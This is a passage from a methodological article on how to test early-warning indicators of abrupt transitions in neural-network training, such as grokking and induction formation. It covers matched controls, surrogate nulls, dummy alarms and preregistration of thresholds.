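Howe then built a language with this property, in which the previous token selects which of two sets of probabilities governs the next token. A previous-token head therefore helps with the task whether or not induction ever forms. Blocked runs in such a language are trap controls, meaning that something other than the transition can make the indicator rise. The previous-token rule raised a false alarm in all ten of these runs, between steps 650 and 4,400.

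| Control runs | Alarms from the previous-token score alone | Alarms when a behavioural signal must also be present |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language, no repetition | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Plain language, one layer | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Trap language, blocked | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The last column shows a stricter rule that Howe had fixed before the trap runs. It raises an alarm only if the previous-token score and a graded measure of the behaviour are both high at the same evaluation. This removed all ten false alarms, though ten runs can't exclude a true false-alarm rate of about one in four. In ten positive runs in the trap language, the stricter rule fired a median of 1,900 steps before the transition and correctly ranked the runs from earliest to latest transition. The behavioural measure alone gave brief false alarms in 2 of 10 runs.

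The zero in the bottom row calls for caution. A network that cannot form induction can hardly become good at copying repeated text, so blocking induction tends to hold down the behavioural signal too. The control was designed to challenge the previous-token score and was a hard test of only that half of the rule. A harder test of the combined rule would keep induction impossible but let networks improve at repeated text by another route, such as the fixed-distance shortcut that Howe closed.

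Trap languages also take some tuning. Howe's first two attempts failed. One language was unlearnable, so previous-token heads would not have helped prediction, and the other was so rich that induction did not form within the budget even in runs where it was possible.

Ecological indicators can give false alarms even in systems that cannot undergo a critical transition. Jäger and Füllsack simulated twelve such systems, all simple curves of growth and decay, with two kinds of noise. In 11 of the 24 combinations, variability and autocorrelation both rose clearly and stayed high to the end.

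The quadratic curve shows why. Its value at step i of 10,000 is (i/10,000)², plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the indicators use a sliding window of 500 steps. In the first window the curve is almost flat, so the standard deviation is about that of the noise. In the last window the curve climbs by nearly 0.1, which raises the standard deviation to about 0.03. The autocorrelation goes from near 0 to about 0.9, since most of the variation in the window is now a smooth climb. Both indicators rise even though the noise stays the same throughout. They don't rise on a straight line, because it climbs by the same amount in every window.

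Jäger and Füllsack removed every false warning by subtracting the trend, whether they estimated it with a line fitted in each window, a polynomial fitted to the whole record or a moving average. Subtracting only the mean, or rescaling the whole record, did not help. Detrending is therefore worth doing before any test of an indicator based on fluctuations.

Control runs without ordinary trends are no use for testing an indicator like the previous-token score, where the rise itself is the signal. Many quantities, such as the size of the weights or the loss on memorised examples, speed up or level off during training for unremarkable reasons. A blocked network that still learns most of its task will show many of these trends. Zhao and colleagues found a natural example in networks learning to add. None of the one-layer networks could handle sums longer than those in training, although they were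 perfect on sums of familiar length.

### Matching the controls to the positive runs

An indicator usually has more time to fire in a control run than in a positive run, because controls continue to the end of the budget, while alarms in a positive run count only before the transition. Suppose a worthless indicator has a 1% chance of firing at each check in any run. Its chance of firing at least once in n checks is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. If positive runs transition after 30 checks and controls last for 100, it will "detect" 26% of transitions and raise false alarms in 63% of controls, so it will look worse than chance even though it performs exactly at chance. If the controls were the shorter runs, it would look useful.

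In the test by Wang and colleagues, runs with a weight decay of 1 grokked at step 3,398 on average, while controls continued to step 6,000. With a reading every 500 steps, that gives about 7 readings before grokking and 12 in each control. The imbalance could be much larger in Xu's experiments, which stopped runs soon after they grokked but let the others continue for up to 200,000 steps. Xu counts the commutator defect as rising once it reaches ten times its early level and an absolute value of at least 20. In operations that never grokked, it reached 30 to 50 times its early level, but some of that growth may be due to the longer training.

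One remedy is to pair each control with a positive run and ignore any alarm in the control after the step at which its partner transitioned. The worthless indicator then has the same alarm rate in both groups. The false-alarm rate over the full length of the controls is still worth reporting, because someone monitoring a live run has no partner run to set a cutoff.

**Logging interval.** Frequent readings give noise more chances to cross a threshold. The interval also changes the meaning of a persistence requirement, since two high readings in a row may be 100 steps apart in one log and 1,000 in another. All runs should therefore have the same interval, and the researcher has to choose it before training because unsaved readings can't be recovered. Wang and colleagues wanted to compare their indicator with a gradient-based one that they could compute only at saved checkpoints. Their checkpoints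 became sparser as training went on, and in a pool of 18 runs only one had enough of them. That run had not grokked, so they could not calculate a detection rate for the gradient-based indicator.

If controls and positive runs have different training settings, an indicator can separate them by detecting the settings. Howe ran into this problem with a promising indicator that measured the spectrum of the network's internal activity and needed no labelled answers. On validation runs, it had given 34,200 steps of warning. Many of the 466 grokking runs it was based on included an intervention, such as an added training objective or a clamp on the size of the weights, and these interventions changed the timing of the transition by a factor of up to about 100. In a confirmation test with fresh runs, the indicator raised false alarms on new controls, and Howe concluded that it had largely been detecting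 the intervention.

If an intervention brings the transition forward and also changes the network's activity, a measure of that change will predict the transition across the pooled runs and score well, even if it predicts nothing within any one recipe. Scoring the indicator separately within each recipe would expose the problem, but only if some recipes produce both outcomes.

The experiment by Wang and colleagues has a similar weakness. Judging by the numbers of runs, the positive runs in their main test seem to have had a weight decay of 1, and all 12 controls 0.5 or less. Weight decay shrinks the weights, so their total size closely tracks this setting. On a related pool of 22 runs, total weight size separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.98. But it failed as a warning, raising no alarm on the test runs even with a threshold chosen to allow false alarms in half the controls. Wang and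 colleagues' own indicator did not behave like a simple measure of weight size, but these controls can't rule out that part of its score also came from the difference in weight decay.

Natural controls can have the same fault. In the fine-tuning study, 12 runs stayed benign throughout, and the monitor raised no false alarm in any of them. But these 12 included every run trained on one dataset. The monitor may have raised no alarm in those runs because of the data, and the study had no positive run on that dataset to compare them with.

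When the training recipe has to change, the change should affect the content of the training and not the amounts. In the study of representational priors, Howe added an objective that pulls together the network's representations of examples in the same group. In one set of runs, examples were grouped by shared answer, and 22 of 30 networks generalised. In the other, the groups had the same sizes but random members, and 0 of 20 networks generalised. Both sets used the objective in the same form and over the same range of strengths, so an indicator can't distinguish them just by detecting the objective.

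Even that match was incomplete, because at the highest strength the random groups also delayed memorisation to around epoch 10,000 or later. Another set of controls matched the first set's weight size at every epoch, without the added objective. None of those 15 runs generalised. Weight size no longer distinguished them from the first set, but matching it made their outputs extreme, so the two sets differed in their outputs instead.

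### Choosing a control set on a fixed budget

Controls take more training steps than positive runs, because a positive run can stop at the transition. Suppose the budget is 600,000 training steps, the transition usually comes near step 6,500, and a control has to run for 20,000 steps, including the horizon. One control then uses about as many steps as three positive runs.

1. Spend about 100,000 steps on a pilot, varying one setting such as the share of useful data, and look for a recipe under which some seeds transition and others don't. The pilot also shows how long the wait is. Its runs stay out of the final test.

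2. If there is such a recipe, put the rest of the budget into it. With an even split, a run costs 13,250 steps on average, so the remaining 500,000 steps pay for about 37 runs, or 18 or 19 of each kind. Nobody can choose the exact numbers, and every run has to stay in the analysis.

3. If every seed transitions, build blocked runs. Before doing so, ask what else could make the indicator rise, and design the task so that this happens in all runs, positive and blocked. Howe's plain and trap languages needed separate sets of positive runs, which a small budget can't afford, so the trap version should come first. For an induction test, 20 positive runs (130,000 steps) and 18 controls (360,000 steps) would fit. Twelve of the controls could lack the training signal and six could have one layer.

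4. If the alarm threshold is to come from the data, keep at least five controls on each side of the split between the runs that set it and the runs that test it. Howe adopted this minimum after a fit with a single control gave a meaningless threshold.

5. Check the behaviour of every control, at every evaluation, up to the end of the horizon. Move any run that transitions out of the control group.

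6. Before scoring the indicator, try to separate the two groups with quantities that ought not to work, such as the size of the weights or the training loss early in the run. If one of them separates the groups almost perfectly, a good score for the indicator will mean little, and the remaining budget is better spent on closer controls than on more of the same.

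## Surrogate data and dummy alarms as null comparisons

Control runs require extra training steps, which usually rules them out for large models. A researcher may have only one training log, or a set of public checkpoints in which every model acquired the ability. The researcher can still compare the indicator with an artificial baseline, which statisticians call a null. One kind is a surrogate, an artificial record that keeps some statistical properties of the real log but contains no approach to a transition. Another is a dummy alarm, which fires without using any information from the network.

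Beating a null rules out only one explanation of an indicator's success, so what a researcher can learn depends on the choice of null. Lehnertz (2024), in *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions*, warns that rejecting a null hypothesis is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a detection method, because the rejection could have many different causes.

| Null | What it keeps | What beating it rules out |
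|---|---|---|
| Shuffled readings | The set of values | The order of the readings is irrelevant |
| Phase-randomised record | Correlations at every lag | Steady fluctuations with the same memory would score as well |
| Autoregressive record | Variance and short-term memory | A simple stable system would score as well |
| Record with drifting noise | The system's stability | A change in the noise alone explains the rise |
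| Random-walk weights | The size of every step | Any path with these step sizes would look the same |
| Shuffled weight matrix | The set of weights in a layer | The sizes of the weights explain the result, whatever their arrangement |
| Random or fixed alarms | The rate or timing of alarms | Alarms unrelated to the network would do as well |

### Artificial records

Shuffled readings are the easiest surrogates to make, but they give the weakest comparison. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* points out that reordering a record destroys its natural autocorrelation. Suppose each reading is 0.9 times the previous one plus a random shock. The variance measured in a window of 100 readings then typically misses the true variance by about 44%. In shuffled copies it misses by only about 14%, because independent readings average out faster. A threshold 30% above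 the true variance is therefore about two standard deviations away for the shuffled copies but less than one for the original record, even though nothing in that record is changing. A researcher who set the threshold using the shuffled copies would get many more false alarms than expected.

The textbook significance test for Kendall's tau assumes independent points, but neighbouring sliding windows share most of their data. Boettiger and Hastings note that with enough readings, this test finds a significant trend whether or not a warning signal exists.

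Phase randomisation produces a surrogate record with the same autocorrelation as the original. It uses the Fourier transform to split the record into waves, then keeps the strength of each wave but shifts its starting point at random. The shifts spread any late burst of variability over the whole record. Simulating records from an autoregressive model gives a similar result. The researcher estimates φ, the share of each deviation that carries over to the next reading, and simulates new records with φ held constant.

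Both methods assume that the real record is stationary, meaning that its statistical properties stay the same throughout. Training logs are seldom stationary. A loss that falls from start to finish, or Howe's previous-token score, will stand out from nearly all such surrogates simply because it has a trend. These surrogates therefore suit only indicators based on fluctuations in detrended data.

Lehnertz notes that the number of surrogates limits how small a chance probability the test can resolve, with at least 20 needed to reach the 5% level and at least 100 to reach the 1% level.

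### Noise that changes by itself

An autoregressive surrogate keeps the noise constant as well as the system's stability. In a real record the noise may change while the stability doesn't. Morr and Boers (2024), in *Detection of Approaching Critical Transitions in Natural Systems Driven by Red Noise*, studied disturbances that have a memory of their own. In their model, the variance of the record is

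κ² / (2λθ(λ + θ))

where λ is the rate at which the system recovers, θ is the rate at which a disturbance fades, and κ is the strength with which disturbances act on the system. Swapping λ and θ leaves the result unchanged, so the variance can't distinguish a system that recovers more slowly from one whose disturbances last longer. The same is true of the autocorrelation. With κ = 1 and λ = 0.4, lowering θ from 2 to 1 raises the variance from 0.26 to 0.89 and the lag-1 autocorrelation from 0.80 to 0.87. An analyst would see both classic warning signs in a system that recovers as fast as ever.

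Morr and Boers drew 5,000 random settings and simulated each one twice, once with λ falling to zero, as at a tipping point, and once with λ constant. The noise drifted in both. Of the five indicators they compared, variance and autocorrelation were the worst at telling the two groups apart. The two best indicators estimated λ directly, either from the autocorrelation at several lags or from the power spectrum. They were almost perfect on records that ran up to the tipping point, but every indicator did worse on only the first 60% of each record.

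When any positive Kendall's tau counted as an alarm, every indicator had a false-alarm rate of about 50%, because the noise was as likely to produce a positive tau as a negative one. A rising indicator is therefore not enough on its own to justify an alarm.

The noise in a training log depends on the batch size and the learning rate, and many recipes change one or both on a schedule. A fair null for a fluctuation-based indicator has to include those changes. Otherwise the indicator may score well only because it detects the schedule.

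### Artificial weights

Indicators computed from a network's weights need artificial weights as their null. Xu measured how much of a network's movement during training lies along a single direction, as a share of the total variance. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* gives shares of 68–83% for modular arithmetic. A random walk with equal steps in a space of many dimensions already has about 61% (6/π²) of its variance along one direction. Xu made the proper comparison, with random walks whose steps matched the real ones in size but pointed in random directions. The real shares were 5 to 20 standard deviations higher than those of the walks.

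So the concentration is more than a by-product of taking many steps, but Xu's later results show that it does not always give warning of a transition. On both the bracket task and the command task (named Dyck and SCAN in the paper), the share was more than three standard deviations above the random walks. In a bracket run it began to fall 2,300 steps before grokking, but on the command task it kept rising during and after grokking.

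Shuffling the entries of a layer's weight matrix keeps every weight but randomizes their arrangement, so it tests whether an unusual feature of the matrix depends on that arrangement. A feature that survives the shuffle comes from the weights' values, for instance from a few very large ones.

Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory*, shuffle the weights in each layer and use the features that survive as their indicator. The event they study is a late loss of generalisation, in which networks that have already grokked train for much longer and their test accuracy falls again. After shuffling a layer, they compute its eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along different directions. Random matrix theory gives the range expected for a matrix of independent random entries, and any eigenvalue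 far above that range counts as an outlier. In the first layer of a small image classifier, they found no outliers before grokking, none at peak test accuracy and nine after the collapse. For the curve that tracks outliers through training, they repeated the shuffle 50 times per layer at each checkpoint so that the result would not depend on a single arrangement.

Prakash and Martin use the period before grokking as a negative control for the later collapse in test accuracy. This is sensible because training accuracy is high and test accuracy low in both periods. But the control comes from earlier in the same runs, so it can't show how often outliers appear in networks that train just as long and keep their test accuracy. They also found many outliers in two large open-weight language models, where the effect on generalisation is still untested, so those outliers could be either correct detections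 or false alarms.

### Simulating the missing comparison group

The surrogates above estimate how often an indicator would raise a false alarm. The method in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* also estimates, from a single record, how often the indicator would detect a real approach to a transition.

1. Fit a stable model to the record. In this model, random shocks disturb a quantity that returns to a fixed level at a constant rate.

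2. Fit a deteriorating model to the same record. Here a parameter r falls steadily with time, r = r₀ − mt. The rate of return is proportional to √r, so it reaches zero at the tipping point.

3. Simulate 500 records from each fitted model.

4. Compute the indicator on all 1,000 records. The 500 stable ones show which threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the share of deteriorating ones above that threshold is the detection rate.

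Boettiger and Hastings tried two indicators, the trend in variance and a likelihood comparison. They calculated variance in a sliding window half as long as the record and measured its trend with Kendall's tau. For the likelihood comparison, they refitted both models to each simulated record and used twice the difference in log-likelihood to measure how much better the deteriorating model explained the data.

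They applied the method to three records. The first had 40 readings from a simulated population in which the death rate rose until the population collapsed. The second had 16 readings from a laboratory tank (a chemostat) of water fleas that experimenters were driving towards a crash. The third had 121 readings from an Antarctic ice core, leading up to a glaciation.

| Record | Detected at 5% false alarms: variance | Detected at 5% false alarms: likelihood | False alarms at 90% detection: variance | False alarms at 90% detection: likelihood |
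|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Chemostat | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Glaciation | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

An indicator with no skill would detect 5% of transitions at a 5% false-alarm rate. The variance trend did no better on the chemostat and glaciation models, even though Boettiger and Hastings had picked the chemostat as an example of rising variance. Its variance did rise, but according to the fitted models, a stable chemostat would show an equally strong rise about as often as one approaching a transition. One of their simulated stable records also had an autocorrelation trend with a tau of 0.7. Simulating stable records provides the comparison missing from the tau of 0.911 that Dakos and colleagues reported.

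The likelihood method looks far better, but the comparison favored it. It compared the two models that had generated the records, so it tested for exactly the difference between them. At a detection rate of 90% on the simulated population, it still gave slightly more false alarms than the variance trend, so which indicator is better can depend on the threshold.

These error rates apply only to data simulated from the fitted models. The 100% for the glaciation means the method made no errors on 500 simulated records of each kind. It does not show that the climate was approaching a tipping point, since the real record may fit neither model. The detection rates may also be too high. If part of the rise in a short record is due to chance, the fitted deterioration will be too steep, and simulated approaches to a tipping point will be easier to detect than real ones.

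The second model is hard to specify for a training log because there is no generally accepted equation for how an indicator behaves as a network approaches grokking, and an equation chosen for convenience would assume the result being tested. A researcher who has a credible model of only the stable case can still estimate the false-alarm rate this way, but should not report a detection rate.

### The commutator defect as an early warning

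Xu's commutator defect seems to give extremely long warnings, which makes it a good indicator to put up against a dummy alarm. Let θ_AB be the weights after an update on batch A and then one on batch B, and θ_BA the weights after the same updates in the opposite order. The defect is

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖)

where g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches, η is the step size and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Xu takes the median over several pairs of batches. The baseline in the alarm rule (ten times the baseline and at least 20) is the median of the first three measurements.

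For small steps, the numerator grows with the curvature of the loss surface times the length of one gradient, while the denominator contains the product of two gradient lengths. The defect therefore scales roughly as curvature divided by gradient length. If the gradients shrink to a tenth and the curvature stays the same, the defect rises tenfold. Gradients tend to shrink as a network memorises its training data, whether or not it later groks. In practice the curvature changes too, so the formula doesn't prove that memorisation sets off the alarm, but it is a reason to check whether it does.

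The alarm fired long before grokking. In the slowest run on the command task, it fired at step 3,000 and the network grokked at step 115,000, so the lead was 97% of the time to grokking. On modular arithmetic at the standard learning rate, the alarm came first in all 12 runs that grokked, by 1,117 steps on average. Xu supports this ordering with a sign test. If an alarm were equally likely to come before or after grokking, the chance of it coming first in all 12 runs would be 2⁻¹², or about 0.0002.

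That null is too easy to beat. Grokking comes late by definition, so almost any event early in training will precede it. The average grokking step was about 1,900 for the fastest of the four operations and at least 2,600 for the others. An alarm fixed at step 1,000 would very probably also have scored 12 out of 12, with the same p-value.

The runs that did not grok are a harder test. In the two operations that never grokked, the defect grew 30- to 50-fold, well past the first half of the alarm rule. It is unclear whether the defect also passed the floor of 20, because Xu reports the growth only as a multiple of the baseline, but it would have if the baseline was above about 0.4 to 0.7. Xu concludes from these operations that onset is "necessary but not sufficient" for grokking, which makes sense only if the alarm fired in them, but gives no count of alarms. Xu also reports comparable growth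 in the defect when the operations that normally grok were trained without weight decay and did not generalise.

The later paper claims "no false positives" based on six controls without weight decay, none of which grokked. The absence of grokking makes them valid controls, but the claim also requires that none of them set off the alarm, and Xu does not report how many did.

Detection is also incomplete. Xu tested six learning rates on modular arithmetic, with three seeds per rate for each of the four operations that grok, for a total of 72 runs. The lead-time analysis uses the 43 runs that grokked and had a detectable onset, which is a detection rate of about 60% if all 72 grokked. Most of the missing runs probably had high learning rates, at which grokking took under 1,000 steps and the defect rose at about the same time.

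### Random alarms and an alarm at step 1,000

Researchers who predict epileptic seizures compare their methods with alarms that fire at random times but at the same average rate. Lehnertz recommends the same comparison for other transitions, with adjustments for those that recur almost periodically. A stricter version shuffles the intervals between the method's own alarms, which keeps any tendency of the alarms to cluster.

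For training runs, the rate of random alarms has to come from positive and control runs together. If nearly every run in the set grokked and had an alarm, random alarms at the same rate will also catch nearly every transition, and the comparison won't measure false alarms.

A fixed alarm is simpler still. Xu lists the grokking step and the alarm step for 11 runs on the command task, so it is easy to work out what would have happened if an alarm had fired at step 1,000 in every run. (This calculation and those that follow from the same list are not Xu's.) Six of the 11 runs give the picture:

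| Grokking step | Defect alarm | Lead of the defect alarm | Lead of the dummy alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | 800 | 900 | 700 |
| 4,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| 7,000 | 1,700 | 5,300 | 6,000 |
| 14,500 | 1,000 | 13,500 | 13,500 |
| 27,000 | 2,000 | 25,000 | 26,000 |
| 115,000 | 3,000 | 112,000 | 114,000 |

The dummy alarm fired before the defect alarm in six of the 11 runs, at the same step in three and later in two. It also gave 1,500 steps of warning in a twelfth run, which grokked without a detectable rise in the defect.

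Xu emphasizes how the lead grows with the grokking step, T. A power-law fit, lead = C × T^α, gives α = 1.18 for the defect over these 11 runs. Xu interprets an exponent above 1 as a sign that the warning window grows faster than the training time, which would make the defect most useful in slow runs. The dummy alarm gives α = 1.21, and its fit is almost as close, with an R² of 0.985 against 0.990 for the defect. On the bracket task, a dummy alarm at step 1,000 gives an α of about 1.27 over the 15 runs listed, while Xu reports 1.13 for the defect over 14 runs.

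Any roughly constant alarm time produces an exponent above 1, because the lead is the grokking step minus a constant. With an alarm at step 1,000, doubling the grokking step from 2,000 to 4,000 triples the lead, from 1,000 to 3,000. Doubling it from 50,000 to 100,000 slightly more than doubles the lead, from 49,000 to 99,000. In general, for an alarm at step c and grokking at step T, the local exponent is T/(T − c), which falls towards 1 as T increases. The fitted value therefore depends heavily on which grokking times are in the sample. Xu's exponent for the bracket task was 0.91 with three learning rates and 1.13 with six.

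The power law also can't hold for long runs. The lead can't exceed the number of steps before grokking, but with an exponent of 1.18 it grows faster than that number and eventually passes it. In Xu's fitted formula, this happens at about 39,000 steps. For the run that grokked at step 115,000, the formula gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before the start of training.

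The defect alarm's timing varies between steps 700 and 3,000, so a fairer null would keep that variation, for example by randomly reassigning the 11 alarm times among the 11 runs. On average, 10.4 of the 11 alarms would still come before grokking, and all 11 would in about 45% of the random assignments. The alarm's perfect record on this task is therefore close to what randomly reassigned alarm times would achieve.

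An indicator that carries information about its own run should do something a fixed alarm can't, such as firing later in runs that grok later. Across all 11 runs, the defect does tend to fire later when grokking is later, but the learning rate affects both times and is known before training. Comparing pairs of runs with the same learning rate avoids this problem. Seven such pairs have different alarm times, and in five of them the run with the later alarm also grokked later, but seven overlapping pairs are far too few to distinguish this pattern from chance.

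### What the interventions add

The dummy alarm undermines the defect's lead times as evidence that the defect predicts grokking. It doesn't affect the results of Xu's intervention experiments, which changed training and measured when grokking occurred.

In the arithmetic runs, Xu weakened the part of each gradient that lay outside the main directions of the network's earlier movement. At 75% strength, this delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps. At full strength, none of 12 runs grokked. Xu also ran the appropriate null comparison, which confined the gradient to the same number of random directions. At intermediate strengths, the random version shifted grokking by fewer than 50 steps. At full strength, it also prevented grokking, because confining a network of 290,000 weights to any 16 directions cripples it. The full-strength result is therefore weaker evidence than the results at partial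 strength.

Raising the defect, however, did not bring grokking closer. Xu repeatedly kicked the weights along the direction in which the two update orders disagreed, with kicks up to 500 times the size of a normal step. All 27 runs grokked at about the usual time, as they did with kicks of the same size in random directions. This fits Xu's conclusion that a high defect is not sufficient for grokking.

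The results on the other tasks are more mixed. On the bracket task, one large kick roughly halved the time to grokking, from 2,900 to 1,500 steps. On the command task, Xu reports that mild noise brought grokking forward by 32% relative to the fastest baseline seed, to about step 8,500. But the baselines grokked between steps 9,500 and 17,500, so the gain over the fastest was about 11%. A 32% gain would fit a baseline of about 12,500 steps. Suppressing the same part of the gradient had a more consistent effect, delaying or preventing grokking on both tasks.

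These experiments support a causal role for movement outside the network's main directions. They don't show that the alarm is necessary, since the twelfth run on the command task grokked without an alarm. The measurements may have been too sparse to catch a brief rise, but someone monitoring the run would have had no warning either way.

Another indicator in Xu's arithmetic study separates the runs better than the defect does. It measures the gap between the second and third strongest directions in the ten most recent weight updates. This gap shrank before grokking in all 12 runs with weight decay, by a factor of 40 on average. It shrank in only one of the 12 matched runs without weight decay, the one that eventually grokked at step 41,700.

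This pattern is more promising, but weight decay differs between the two groups, and another measure of the same updates separated them completely before any network had grokked. Xu also calculated the shrinkage up to the grokking step, so the outcome determined where each record ended. A stronger test would apply a fixed threshold forwards in time and include non-grokking runs with the same weight decay, which could come from the two operations that never grokked.

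## Fixing the event, the threshold and the analysis in advance

Anyone testing an indicator has to decide what counts as the transition, when the alarm goes off and which runs to include. A researcher who makes these decisions after seeing the results can make a weak indicator look strong, often without meaning to, because each choice seems reasonable by itself. Preregistration guards against this by putting the hypotheses, thresholds and analysis plan in a dated public record before the data exist.

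*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much such choices can matter. The experiment tested whether mentioning a number beforehand pulls a language model's later estimate towards it. Combining nine models with different prompts, questions and rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. The effect was stronger than it usually is in people in some versions, absent in others and reversed in others. A researcher who reported only a few versions could have supported any of these conclusions.

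### The event

In three of Xu's runs on the bracket task, the learning rate was so high that test accuracy crossed the 98% line 80 to 87 times. One of these runs first reached 98% at step 900, but it did not stay there for three evaluations in a row until step 11,900. The commutator defect raised its alarm at step 900. Under the sustained criterion, the alarm came 11,000 steps before the transition. If the first crossing had counted as the transition, the lead would have been zero and the run a miss. Xu had already used the sustained criterion in the arithmetic study, so this run is unlikely to have influenced the choice.

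A sustained criterion also requires choosing whether to date the transition to the first or the last of the three evaluations. With an evaluation every 500 steps, the two dates are 1,000 steps apart, which is more than the median lead of Howe's previous-token rule.

Howe originally placed the transition at the point where a run reached 50% of its own maximum. This rule failed twice, once because of an outlier late in the training of a Pythia model. If copying ability settles at 9 nats but one late checkpoint is measured at 20, the threshold rises from 4.5 to 10 nats, and the transition moves from the real improvement to the outlier. A relative rule also produces transitions in runs that have none, since a blocked run that peaks at 0.1 nats still passes 0.05. Howe replaced this rule with the absolute 2-nat criterion used for the induction runs.

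The definition also has to cover abilities that disappear. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained a small language model that learned to follow a girl's name with "she". It scored 0.94 on held-out examples by step 925 and close to zero by step 3,500. Whether this run counts as having a transition depends on whether the researcher looks at every evaluation or only the last one. Li and Sreedhar had fixed five possible outcomes in advance, including one for an ability that appears and then disappears.

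### Metrics that create or remove a jump

The choice of metric can determine whether there is an abrupt transition. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the metric often produces the abrupt transition. If a model independently gets each token of a five-token answer right with probability p, the chance of a fully correct answer is p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the average number of correct tokens rises evenly, from 2.5 to 3.5 to 4.5, but the share of fully correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%.

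More than 92% of the emergent abilities researchers identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored one family of models with a metric that accounts for the model's confidence, the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps in image networks by choosing a strict metric.

Later work has narrowed this claim. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object that a metric giving partial credit can miss what matters. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also describe experiments by Du and colleagues (2024) in which jumps persisted under two continuous metrics. Zhao and colleagues found that successful and failed runs still formed two clusters when they measured loss instead of accuracy. However,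 Berti and colleagues also cite an analysis of thousands of public models by Sun and Wang (2025), which found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

Much of this debate concerns comparisons between models of different sizes, but an early-warning indicator follows one model through training, where the evidence for real jumps is better. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures during training. Howe's measure of copying is also continuous, and in the Pythia models it rose from 0.022 to 9.7 nats between neighbouring checkpoints. The later checkpoint had been trained on about twice as many tokens, though, so the rise may have been less sudden than it looks.

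Even when a transition is real, a strict metric can lengthen the apparent warning. Suppose the transition is defined as the point where 90% of five-token answers are fully correct. In the example above, the model gets 90% of single tokens right when only 59% of its answers are fully correct. An alarm set at 90% token accuracy would therefore go off before every such transition, although both metrics track the same progress. A registration can guard against this by naming a continuous measure of the same behaviour and requiring the indicator to give more warning than that measure does.

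### The alarm threshold

A threshold looks better than it is when the researcher tunes it and scores it on the same runs. For example, a researcher might have ten positive runs, ten controls and a worthless indicator that scores every run at random. If the researcher picks the threshold with the largest gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, that gap will average 23 percentage points, and about one time in five it will be 40 points or more. On fresh runs, the same threshold will have an average gap of zero. Trying several indicators makes the problem worse. With five independent worthless indicators, the chance that at least one shows a gap of 40 points or more is 69%.

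More data reduces the bias. In the example of the worthless indicator, the average gap would fall to about 8 points with 100 runs of each kind. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured the same effect in medicine. When researchers chose the cutoff and scored it on the same 100 people, they overstated the share of cases detected by 6.4 percentage points on average. With 1,000 people, the error was 1.8 points. A cutoff fixed beforehand gave estimates in line with those for the whole population.

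Howe's protocol sets the threshold on one group of runs, allowing false alarms in at most 5% of the controls. It then freezes the threshold and scores fresh runs once. With fewer than 20 controls, a 5% cap means that none of them may raise an alarm, but the true false-alarm rate can still be above 5%. If the threshold sits just above the highest score among n controls, a fresh control of the same kind will exceed that score with probability 1/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to have the top score. With Howe's minimum of five controls, that probability is one in six, and getting it down to 5% takes 19 controls. The false-alarm rate therefore has to be estimated from fresh controls, even when no calibration control raised an alarm.

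Scoring the test runs only once matters because a researcher who adjusts the rule after each look at them is tuning on them. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of networks that model fluids, used software that kept the test data sealed unless the registration was in place and unmodified. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) instead lists every use of its test data after the plan was frozen, and discloses that one experiment used the data earlier because two clauses of the plan contradicted each other.

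### Preprocessing, data split and exclusions

Four window lengths, three ways of removing trends and three levels of smoothing give 36 versions of one indicator. Picking the version that does best on the positive runs, as O'Brien and colleagues did for their lakes, inflates the detection rate. Smoothing can also make an alarm depend on later data. With a reading every 500 steps, a centred average of five readings uses data from up to 1,000 steps ahead. A trailing average avoids this because it uses no later readings.

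The split between calibration and test data should separate whole runs, because readings from the same run resemble one another. The registration also has to fix the number of runs. Xu's lead-time exponent for the bracket task rose above 1 only when Xu added three learning rates after a first analysis. Xu argues that the wider range is more accurate, which may be right, but a researcher who keeps adding runs until the result is pleasing will tend to find the expected answer. Li and Sreedhar ruled this out by forbidding new seeds once they had read a verdict. They also trained a separate set of runs for a later replication and did not evaluate them.

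Excluding runs can cause an indicator's misses to be treated as missing data. Xu reports a positive lead time in "11 of 11" grokking runs on the command task. This count omits the twelfth run, which grokked without an alarm. A safe rule excludes runs only for faults such as a crash, regardless of the indicator's result.

Li and Sreedhar registered in advance the conditions under which they would refuse to score a prediction, for instance if an edit to the training data also damaged unrelated abilities. Of 42 predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 were unscoreable. The success rate is 65% among scored predictions but 52% among all predictions, so a reader needs all three counts. The rule also voided a prediction that would have passed, so it did not only discard failures.

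### The success bar and the failure criterion

The threshold has to be fixed in advance because, when a result falls close to it, a small change afterward would reverse the verdict. Howe required the transition steps of the 30 positive runs to differ by a factor of at least 1.3, so that there would be something to forecast, and the actual factor was 1.31. One of Li and Sreedhar's predictions missed its threshold by 0.008.

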